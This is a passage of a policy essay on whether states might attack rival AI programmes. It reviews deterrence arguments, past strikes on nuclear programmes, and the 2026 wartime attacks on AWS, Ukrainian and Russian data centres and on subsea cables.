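Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could hand more and more of its research to AI without anyone agreeing on when a recursion began.

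They also write in their reply that early attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line, and that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the attacker. These claims are in tension, because a company whose training run fails for no clear reason may blame a software fault or the wrong country. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but the victim can't learn from it whose line it crossed or what it should do differently.

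### How likely is an attack?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that China would disrupt American AI development and that the United States would then back down, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

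The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. That would not necessarily lead to war, since the United States might rebuild in protected sites instead. All three figures are personal guesses, but they show that a forecaster can expect deterrence to succeed and still see a large risk that it fails.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful that war would follow. They examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out four variables that affect the danger:

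- how the balance of power is likely to shift, including how far and how fast
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The first three correspond roughly to the terms in the simple model. The fourth matters because a leader who expects war anyway has less to lose by starting it early.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. MAIM mostly concerns the opposite case, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader. But a leader can also fear decline. If its monopoly gave it a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and this would drop to 50 per cent once its rival caught up, it would lose as much as A does in the example. The leader might also have better weapons and less doubt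 about what AGI could do.

The danger of an attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit to whoever gets there first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this in *Import AI 430* (2025) that teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become might make them more willing to attack. Companies and officials who say that the winner of the race will dominate the world may therefore add to the risk, whether or not they are right.

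Games and exercises have not settled the question. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the stable outcome when they play only once. But real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish attacks, which usually makes cooperation easier.

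*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants advised a simulated American national security adviser during a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. They stressed understanding the rival's AI and strengthening the government's own abilities. That is mildly reassuring, but people in an exercise don't face the pressures of a real crisis.

Some American analysts want the government to plan for an attack. In August 2026 CNAS recommended a simulation to work out when and how Washington might prevent China from building AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. Such planning doesn't mean that an attack is likely, but Chinese officials may think it does.

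### Protection instead of threats

Mazarr would rather the United States and China promised not to attack each other's AI programmes. Because neither would fully trust the other's promise, he also wants the United States to spread out its data centres, protect them and prepare to recover from attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, as well as ways to counter a rival's new AI weapons.

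In the example, if protection halved the chance that an attack would prevent the shift in power, the gain from attacking would drop from 0.4 to 0.2. The attack would then be worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war was below 2 per cent, instead of 6. Protection also works against an anonymous attacker, whom the victim can't threaten with retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja fear that heavily protecting data centres would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. A rival might attack before the new defences were finished, because an attack would be less likely to succeed later. But leaving data centres easy to sabotage also leaves them open to criminals and spies, who might steal the AI systems that everyone is worried about. Introducing ordinary security gradually seems less provocative than suddenly moving data centres into bunkers.

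### Taiwan's chip plants

An attack on Taiwan's chip industry would affect future data centres more than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. If its plants stopped production, American companies could keep using the chips they already had and might still finish a project that was near completion. The damage would be much greater in a race that lasted for years.

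Taiwan's chip plants give China a possible reason to blockade or invade the island. American export controls may strengthen that reason, because China would lose fewer advanced AI chips than the United States if the plants stopped supplying them. But China also buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and an invasion could fail or lead to war with the United States. Capturing the plants might not solve China's chip shortage, because they depend on foreign machines, software and spare parts.

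The plants could also become targets in a war that began for other reasons. Taiwan or the United States might disable them to keep China from using them, and China might destroy them if it saw no hope of capturing them. Taiwan and the United States have less reason to disable them, however, because China couldn't run them for long without foreign suppliers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, and TSMC has already started production in Arizona. This shift could raise or lower the risk of war. China might act against Taiwan while it could still cut off American chip supplies, or it might wait in the hope that Washington would become less willing to defend the island.

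China claimed Taiwan long before the race to build AI, and it would probably still claim it if the island made no chips. Taiwan's chip plants are therefore more likely to affect the timing and stakes of a war than to cause one on their own. A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI programmes elsewhere. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun.

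## What does the history of attacks on nuclear programmes show?

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI programme, because both use force to stop a technology before it shifts the balance of power. Several of these attacks delayed a nuclear programme, but few ended one. They are a poor guide to how China or the United States would react, because nearly all the states attacked lacked nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons since 1941, and describes many others that governments considered and rejected.

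### Attacks that governments decided against

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, so it could have attacked the Soviet programme without fear of nuclear retaliation. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how airpower theorists saw a great advantage in attacking first. But in May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

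*NSC 68*, a 1950 policy paper by the National Security Council, also argued that atomic bombs could help win a long war but would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces might still take over most of Europe and Asia. The paper added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Burdette and Demelash think a state might fight to keep a monopoly on AGI, but the United States did not fight to keep its monopoly on the bomb, partly because the bomb could not guarantee a quick victory.

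China's nuclear programme worried President Kennedy so much that he wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy it, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs studied ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons plants, and warned that even open force might not work. American officials also discussed a raid by Taiwanese commandos and twice sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, but he showed no interest.

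Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, supplied many of the arguments against attacking China's nuclear programme. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises his memos, in which he argued that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme, that China could rebuild, and that an unprovoked attack would do lasting political damage. He also expected a nuclear-armed China to behave cautiously. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack it without provocation. The president was weeks away from an election and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam.

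In August 1964, CIA analysts predicted that China would not test its first bomb before the end of the year, because they thought the bomb would use plutonium and that China could not yet have enough. China tested the bomb on 16 October, using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts believed was behind schedule. If the United States had bombed only the suspected plutonium reactor, it would have missed the source of the bomb's uranium.

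Five years later the Soviet Union may have considered attacking the same programme. In March 1969 Chinese troops killed about 50 Soviet soldiers in a clash over a border island. That August a KGB intelligence officer asked an American official how Washington would react if Soviet forces destroyed China's nuclear sites. Burr (2001), who edited the American documents on the crisis, leaves open whether this was a bluff, a test of reactions to a real plan, or both. The State Department put the chance of an attack at less than 50 per cent. Its specialists thought a strike could not remove the Chinese threat permanently and might start a major war.

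China already had nuclear weapons by then. Its leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time they have done so, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Border talks opened in October 1969 and the crisis ended. The Soviet threats may have helped persuade China to negotiate, but they also led a nuclear-armed state to prepare for war.

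### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor France was supplying to Iraq, before it had started operating. The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back at the time. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

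Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear programme. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of what Osirak could produce in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA's) to 8 (Israel's). Without interference, Iraq would therefore have needed between about seven months and five years to make enough for one bomb. But it would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times to do so, and French technicians worked at the site. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it noticed the rods being moved.

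After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught Iraqi officials how to disguise and disperse their plants.

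Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further, concluding that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter, by contrast, describes the reactor as part of an existing effort to get a bomb. Some of his evidence comes from former Iraqi scientists who contradict each other, and critics accused one of them of exaggerating his own role. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel helped to create the programme it wanted to prevent, whereas if a weapons programme already existed, the raid changed its size and methods.

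Reiter tries to rebut Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which posed difficult engineering problems. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that this route was harder and slower, but finds that after a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

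Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. But the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped its nuclear programme, so people who credit the raid with keeping Iraq from getting a bomb are partly crediting it with the effects of a much larger war.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped to build at al-Kibar in Syria. The reactor had not yet started operating. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it. President Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he feared the political reaction to attacking a country without warning.

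Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and there is no public sign that it rebuilt the reactor. Fuhrmann notes that few governments condemned the attack.

Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor is probably the most successful attack on a nuclear programme on record, but the circumstances helped. Syria's programme depended on one unfinished reactor and a foreign supplier. Syria also denied that the building was a reactor, which would have made open retaliation awkward. Civil war began in 2011, so Syria's failure to restart the programme can't be attributed to the bombing alone.

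### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while hiding the changes from the plant's operators. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most specialists attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted responsibility.

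In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet probably damaged many of those removed, but Iran's centrifuges often failed on their own, so the exact number it damaged is uncertain. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and its production of enriched uranium continued to rise. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed the nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years.

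Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013, which some analysts consider retaliation. Iran kept expanding its nuclear programme and had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. The 2015 nuclear agreement cut that number to about 6,000, a far larger reduction than Stuxnet achieved. But President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran later expanded enrichment again.

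### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began a much larger attack on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 very heavy bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain. An American submarine also fired cruise missiles at Isfahan that day. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

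The length of the delay was disputed from the start. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency suggested a delay of only a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things, as rebuilding a large enrichment plant takes longer than using surviving machines in a small hidden one.

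The most important uncertainty was what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, so inspectors could not check how much had survived or where it was. The strikes had damaged the known plants, but they also left outsiders knowing less about the programme.

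The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, and this time Iran's retaliation also hit data centres in the Gulf. Perry World House wrote in late 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities had so far failed, as had attempts to force Iran to negotiate the programme away. The strikes may still have delayed a bomb, but a second round within about a year suggests that the attackers did not think the first had solved the problem.

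### What makes an attack more likely?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) is a statistical study of when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Its data set covers every case the authors found between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two countries had previously been in violent conflict, if the target had a highly autocratic government, or if their foreign policy interests differed. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

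Another team got the same estimate for violent conflict in 2020 using the original data and code, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that past conflict causes attacks. Attacks are also rare, so a few cases can strongly influence the results.

The finding about retaliation seems to conflict with the historical record. Fuhrmann also reports that India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and that the prospect of serious military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. Part of the explanation may be that the data set includes attacks that governments considered and rejected. A serious threat can lead a government to consider an attack that it later rejects because of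 the likely military or diplomatic consequences.

The larger problem with applying the study to AI is that it covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show how much those weapons would deter an attack. The United States and China both have them. The two countries do fit the profile in some ways, because they fought each other in Korea and have different interests, and China is an autocracy.

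### How similar are AI programmes as targets?

The table compares the typical target of past attacks with a leading AI programme.

| | Nuclear programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants are hard to hide, but spies and inspectors have missed some | Data centres are easy to see, but their most important work is not |
| Number of sites | Sometimes one essential plant | Many data centres, some of which can replace others |
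| Rebuilding | Slow for plants, faster if machines and uranium survive | Slow for chips and buildings, but trained models are easy to copy |
| Civilian use | Some sites produce electricity or do research | Most data centres serve businesses and the public |
| Nuclear weapons | Almost no target had them | Both leading countries have them |

The raids on Iraq and Syria destroyed their main targets because each country depended heavily on one reactor. Iran was harder to attack because it had several important sites. A leading AI programme also has several important sites, except when one company needs a single very large data centre to train its next model. Even then, bombing that data centre would not destroy existing models if the company had copies elsewhere. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because it did not know that they existed or where they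 were. An attacker could miss a secret data centre for the same reason.

However, a short delay could matter more in AI than it did for Iran's nuclear programme. Iran was not trying to finish before a rival, so it could replace 1,000 centrifuges within months and carry on. In a close AI race, a delay of a few months might decide who gets ahead, unless progress is gradual.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a country just starting a nuclear programme may give up after an attack, while one that has mastered the technology may speed up. This is a hypothesis based on few cases. In AI, the United States and China would clearly belong to the advanced group. They have less room than Iraq did to increase their effort, because their companies already spend enormous sums on AI. But they could still move research to secret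 sites, as Iraq did, which would make it harder for rivals to check what they were building.

History is almost no guide to an open attack on a nuclear-armed country's AI programme. Fuhrmann describes only one actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear site. In 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed by a wide margin. The two countries were already exchanging threats in wartime, so the case is weak evidence about a surprise attack in peacetime. China's alert in 1969 is a better warning of what might follow such an attack.

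Covert sabotage of nuclear programmes is easier to compare with attacks on AI programmes. In 1979, two years before the air raid, Israeli agents blew up parts for Iraq's reactor at a French factory. During the Second World War, the Allies and Norwegian saboteurs repeatedly attacked the supply of heavy water that Germany's nuclear programme needed. One bombing raid in 1943 delayed production by only a few months, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the remaining supplies. Together with Stuxnet, these cases suggest that an attacker trying to hold back an AI programme would probably have to keep sabotaging it and risk discovery each time.

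Civilian status did not reliably protect nuclear sites. Osirak was attacked even though it was officially a research reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s. Data centres have many more civilian users than either site had, so an attack could disrupt hospitals, banks and businesses far from the AI project it was meant to stop.

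## Which data centres have been attacked in war, and what did the attacks do?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked commercial data centres in 2026, and American and Israeli strikes reportedly hit some in Iran. The attacks interrupted banking, taxi services and internet access, and some of Amazon's customers permanently lost data. There is no public sign that any slowed the leading AI developers.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Weapon | Reported damage |
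|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain | Iranian drones | Fire, water damage and loss of power |
| Unclear | At least two data centres in Tehran | American and Israeli strikes | Unclear |
| 21 July | Amazon in Bahrain | Iranian missiles | Further damage to a region already offline |
| 23 September | MiroHost in Kyiv | Unclear (Russian attack) | Site out of action |
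| 25 September | Datagroup in Kyiv | Russian drone | Four people dead and the site damaged |
| From 8 October | Three Yandex sites in Russia | Ukrainian drones | Two sites still offline a week later |
| 14 October | Sberbank site in Russia, under construction | Ukrainian drones | Disputed |

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. Daryna Antoniuk of Recorded Future News describes these zones as physically separate sites with their own power, networking and cooling. A customer that runs its software in several zones should be able to keep it running if one zone fails.

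The AWS region in the Emirates had three zones. On the afternoon of 1 March, objects struck one of them and started a fire, according to an AWS message quoted by 404 Media. Firefighters shut off the power, including the backup generators. At first, most AWS services shifted away from the burning zone and were recovering, according to an AWS update preserved by IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages. Then a second zone failed, and early on 2 March a site in Bahrain also lost power.

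AWS first described these as power problems. On 3 March it said drones had directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and another had hit near a site in Bahrain, according to the messages in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The third zone in the Emirates kept running, but some of its services depended on the two damaged zones.

Three large banks in the Emirates, two payment companies and Careem, a taxi and food-delivery app, reported outages, according to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The damage also affected companies that run their own products on AWS. One of them, the data-analysis company Snowflake, warned in an incident report, *AWS* (2026), that customers in the region might be unable to sign in or run queries.

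AWS first expected the Bahrain site to take "many hours" to recover, then at least a day, and then stopped giving an estimate. A second zone failed in April, which took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. In September the database company MongoDB marked the incident as resolved on its status page, but its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) explained that the incident was still going on. MongoDB customers' systems in Bahrain could not run, move elsewhere or recover from backups.

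On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first zone hit in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copying data while they still could. AWS was still working on the other two zones in the Emirates, including the one that had been running normally in March. It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

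Accounts differ on whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site in March. AWS reported only a strike nearby. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), an article in Fortune, cites a claim by Iran's Fars News Agency that the attack was deliberate and meant to identify how such centres support the enemy's armed forces. Both accounts could be true if the drone was aimed at the site and missed. Fars could also have described an accidental near miss as deliberate.

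There is less doubt about Iran's missile attack on 21 July. Goldman reports for CNN in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that Iran said it had struck the Bahrain site again because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Goldman dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, but AWS's messages show that the damage began on 2 March. The later date may come from an AWS status update of 30 April, which MongoDB cites.

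### Why losing two zones was so much worse than losing one

Suppose each of three zones normally uses two-thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at full capacity. If two fail, the last one can do only half of the region's usual work.

Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it. A copy that loses contact with the other two can't detect whether they have stopped or are still running behind a broken connection. If both sides kept accepting changes, a bank could end up with two different balances for one account. So when two zones fail, the database stops accepting changes, even though the third copy is intact.

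Engineers accept this limit because two zones rarely fail together by accident. If each zone had a one in 1,000 chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others, at least two would be down on the same day about once in 900 years. Fires and burst pipes in different zones are roughly independent, but drone attacks are not, because someone who wants to disable a region can send drones to all of its zones on the same day.

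AWS's Bahrain region also kept working after it lost one zone, in March, and went offline when it lost a second, in April. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

A customer that loses a whole region is protected only if it has a copy of its data outside that region. Christian explains that many banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf could not legally keep such a copy, because data residency rules required their data to stay in the country. Governments usually adopt these rules to keep control of sensitive information. As a result, some organisations had to wait for damaged buildings to reopen.

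An attacker can stop servers without hitting them, by cutting off their power or cooling. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so operators must shut them down quickly if the cooling fails. In Bahrain, a drone that landed nearby cut the power. In the Emirates, firefighters cut the electricity while fighting the fires, and AWS reported that water from fire suppression had caused further damage at some of its sites.

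Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre owners, says operators could put protective screens around generators and ventilation units. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA, quoted by Goldman, doubts that much can be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones. Screens might stop fragments from a near miss like the one in Bahrain but would probably do little against a missile.

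### Strikes in Iran and threats against American firms

Much less is public about data centres inside Iran. The non-profit Holistic Resilience, cited in Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus*, reported that American and Israeli strikes had hit at least two in Tehran. Goldman writes that the United States attacked one Iranian data centre in response to Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Without reliable reports of what these sites did or how long they were offline, outsiders cannot compare the damage with the damage at Amazon's data centres.

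Goldman counts at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked in the Gulf region by August. Totals like this depend on what is counted. Bahrain would appear more than once in a list of attacks but only once in a list of buildings, or not at all if near misses were excluded.

Iran threatened many more sites than it is known to have hit. On 11 March the Tasnim News Agency, which has close links to the Iranian authorities, listed dozens of facilities in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". They included data centres owned by Microsoft and Google, according to The Intercept (2026). Goldman describes a list of 29 targets from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which may be the same list. The Intercept also reported that it was not publicly known whether the Amazon sites that were hit served military users.

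By the end of March, Iran had also threatened the regional offices of 18 American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Google. It named OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

Even threats that Iran did not carry out affected construction plans and insurance. Reuters reported in September that the Emirates were revising their plans for a major AI data centre and considering spreading it over several sites or building parts of it underground. Insurance has also become more expensive, and Goldman reports that some insurers no longer want to cover certain risks. These effects may slow construction in the Gulf more than the damage did, but companies could build the same capacity elsewhere.

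### Russian attacks in Kyiv

On 23 September a Russian attack hit a Kyiv data centre belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian web hosting company, while the staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in 20 lost service, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian equipment, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, a Scientific American article translated into Ukrainian.

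The article uses both "destroyed" and "damaged" for the MiroHost site. The difference affects estimates of how long repairs will take, because a building with a burnt roof may still contain working servers. MiroHost's customers may not have noticed a difference, since the company's capacity abroad replaced the site either way.

Two days later a Russian drone hit a site owned by the internet provider Datagroup in a central Kyiv business district. The attack killed four people and injured seven, according to Tom's Hardware and TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). This attack and strikes on other network sites left about 100,000 households without internet. Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site, and that Russia was also targeting data centres owned by four other companies.

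Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, answered that the site was civilian and that people need the internet for warnings of incoming missiles and drones. An outage could therefore endanger people far from the building. A Ukrainian official expected the disruption to stay local, because the country's internet is highly decentralised.

### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine retaliated in October with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Thousands of businesses and households had trouble with online shopping, payments, taxis and food deliveries, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Politico report. The attacks were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, and a senior official familiar with the operation said Ukraine also wanted to show Russia that "two can play this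 game".

A week after the first strike, two of the three sites were still offline. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told Politico that nobody really knew how bad the damage was. He expected replacement equipment to be hard to find, because Russia must import most of it while facing sanctions and high global demand. According to Mint, Russian rules on keeping data in the country also limit the use of foreign backups like those that had protected most of MiroHost's customers.

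The historian Phillips O'Brien argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that the attacks were effective. Because Russian messages played them down, he infers that Russia was worried. That is weak evidence, since Russia would probably say the same if the damage were small. The two sites that stayed offline support his case better.

The Yandex attacks are the ones most likely to have damaged AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the company's three supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine struck. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace. The Russian news site Meduza reported that two of the three were at Sasovo, according to Young Journalists Club's *گسترش شتابان هوش مصنوعی در حال تغییر معادلات قدرت*, an Iranian summary of a report in Time.

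None of this shows that drones destroyed the supercomputers, which might be intact but without power. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set back Russian AI further but to have little effect on the global race, because Russia may already be three to five years behind the United States and China.

On 14 October Ukrainian drones struck a large Sberbank data centre in the Saratov region. An executive at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said the attack had not affected its services. UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war* says a large internet outage followed. The bank has an interest in reassuring its customers, but its account seems more plausible because the site was still under construction and probably carried little traffic. The outage may have had another cause.

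The most widespread claim was that the Yandex outages were connected to a sharp fall in activity by Russian bots, which are automated social media accounts. *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026) makes this connection, and President Zelensky suggested it too, but others soon disputed it. Checking the claim would require counts of automated accounts before and after the strikes and evidence that those accounts ran on Yandex's servers, neither of which users can provide by noticing fewer suspicious replies.

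### Earlier attacks on broadcasters and networks

Armed forces attacked communications long before cloud computing existed. On 23 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed 16 employees. NATO called the station part of the government's propaganda machine and said that its equipment also served military communications. Broadcasts resumed within hours because the network had other equipment. MiroHost likewise kept most of its service after losing a building in 2026.

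Microsoft reported in June 2022 that a Russian cruise missile had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre early in the invasion, although Goldman calls physical attacks on data centres "unique to 2026". Shortly before the war, Ukraine had changed its law so that agencies could store data in commercial clouds, and it moved much of that data to other European countries. The attacks of 2026 were new mainly because they hit large commercial sites that many unrelated customers shared.

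Russian missiles and shells also hit television towers, telephone masts and cables in Ukraine from the first weeks of the war. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022) compared physical attacks with Russian hacking of the same kinds of target, including communications, electricity and transport. For almost all of them, physical weapons seemed to have done "multiple orders of magnitude more damage", or at least a hundred times as much.

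Hackers have disrupted whole data centres too. In January 2024 a cyberattack on one in Ukraine affected the state railway, the postal service and an energy company, according to *Dateline Ashburn* (Marx, 2025). That April, hackers reportedly destroyed more than 300 terabytes of data at a centre used by Russia's arms industry. Hackers can therefore destroy data as thoroughly as a drone can, but they usually leave the building and chips intact, so an owner with backups can recover sooner.

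### Cut subsea cables

Data centres on different continents exchange nearly all their data through cables on the seabed. The industry records roughly 150 to 200 cable faults a year, most of them caused by fishing gear and dragged anchors. Some faults will therefore happen during a political crisis by coincidence, and a ship's crew can easily pass off deliberate damage as an accident.

The best-known disputes are over cables in the Baltic Sea. In November 2024 two data cables failed within about a day of each other, one between Lithuania and Sweden and the other between Finland and Germany. Suspicion fell on the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese cargo ship that had sailed over both cables. Germany's defence minister said nobody believed the cuts were accidental, but Swedish investigators later could not establish whether the crew had dragged the anchor on purpose.

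On 25 December 2024 the oil tanker Eagle S, carrying fuel from Russia, damaged a power cable and several data cables between Finland and Estonia. Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers. In October 2025 a Helsinki court ruled that Finland had no jurisdiction and dismissed the case without deciding whether the damage was intentional.

In June 2025 a court in Taiwan sentenced the Chinese captain of the Hong Tai 58 to three years in prison for intentionally cutting a cable between Taiwan's main island and the Penghu islands. The verdict concerned the captain's own conduct and did not show that the Chinese government had ordered it, a common gap in the evidence about cables.

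War can also cut undersea cables by accident. In February 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen hit the cargo ship Rubymar with a missile, and American officials said its anchor probably cut three cables in the Red Sea as the abandoned ship drifted. Operators rerouted much of the traffic, as they usually can because most countries have several cables. Connections may still slow down, and small islands may lose their connection entirely.

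In October 2026 Iran's security chief warned that data centres in the Gulf and the subsea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Attacking both would do more harm than attacking either alone. After the March strikes, many of Amazon's customers recovered by copying their data to other regions, which required working cables.

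## Are data centres lawful targets, and does competition over AI make attacks on them more likely?

A data centre is a lawful target in war if it helps an enemy's armed forces and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage, provided that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A data centre that serves only civilians is not a lawful target. It is still unclear whether the Amazon sites that Iran attacked in March 2026 were lawful targets. Competition over AI probably did not cause that attack or the others in 2026. But it could make later attacks more likely, because it pushes armed forces to use commercial AI and has led American companies to plan enormous AI sites within range of Iranian missiles.

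### The legal test

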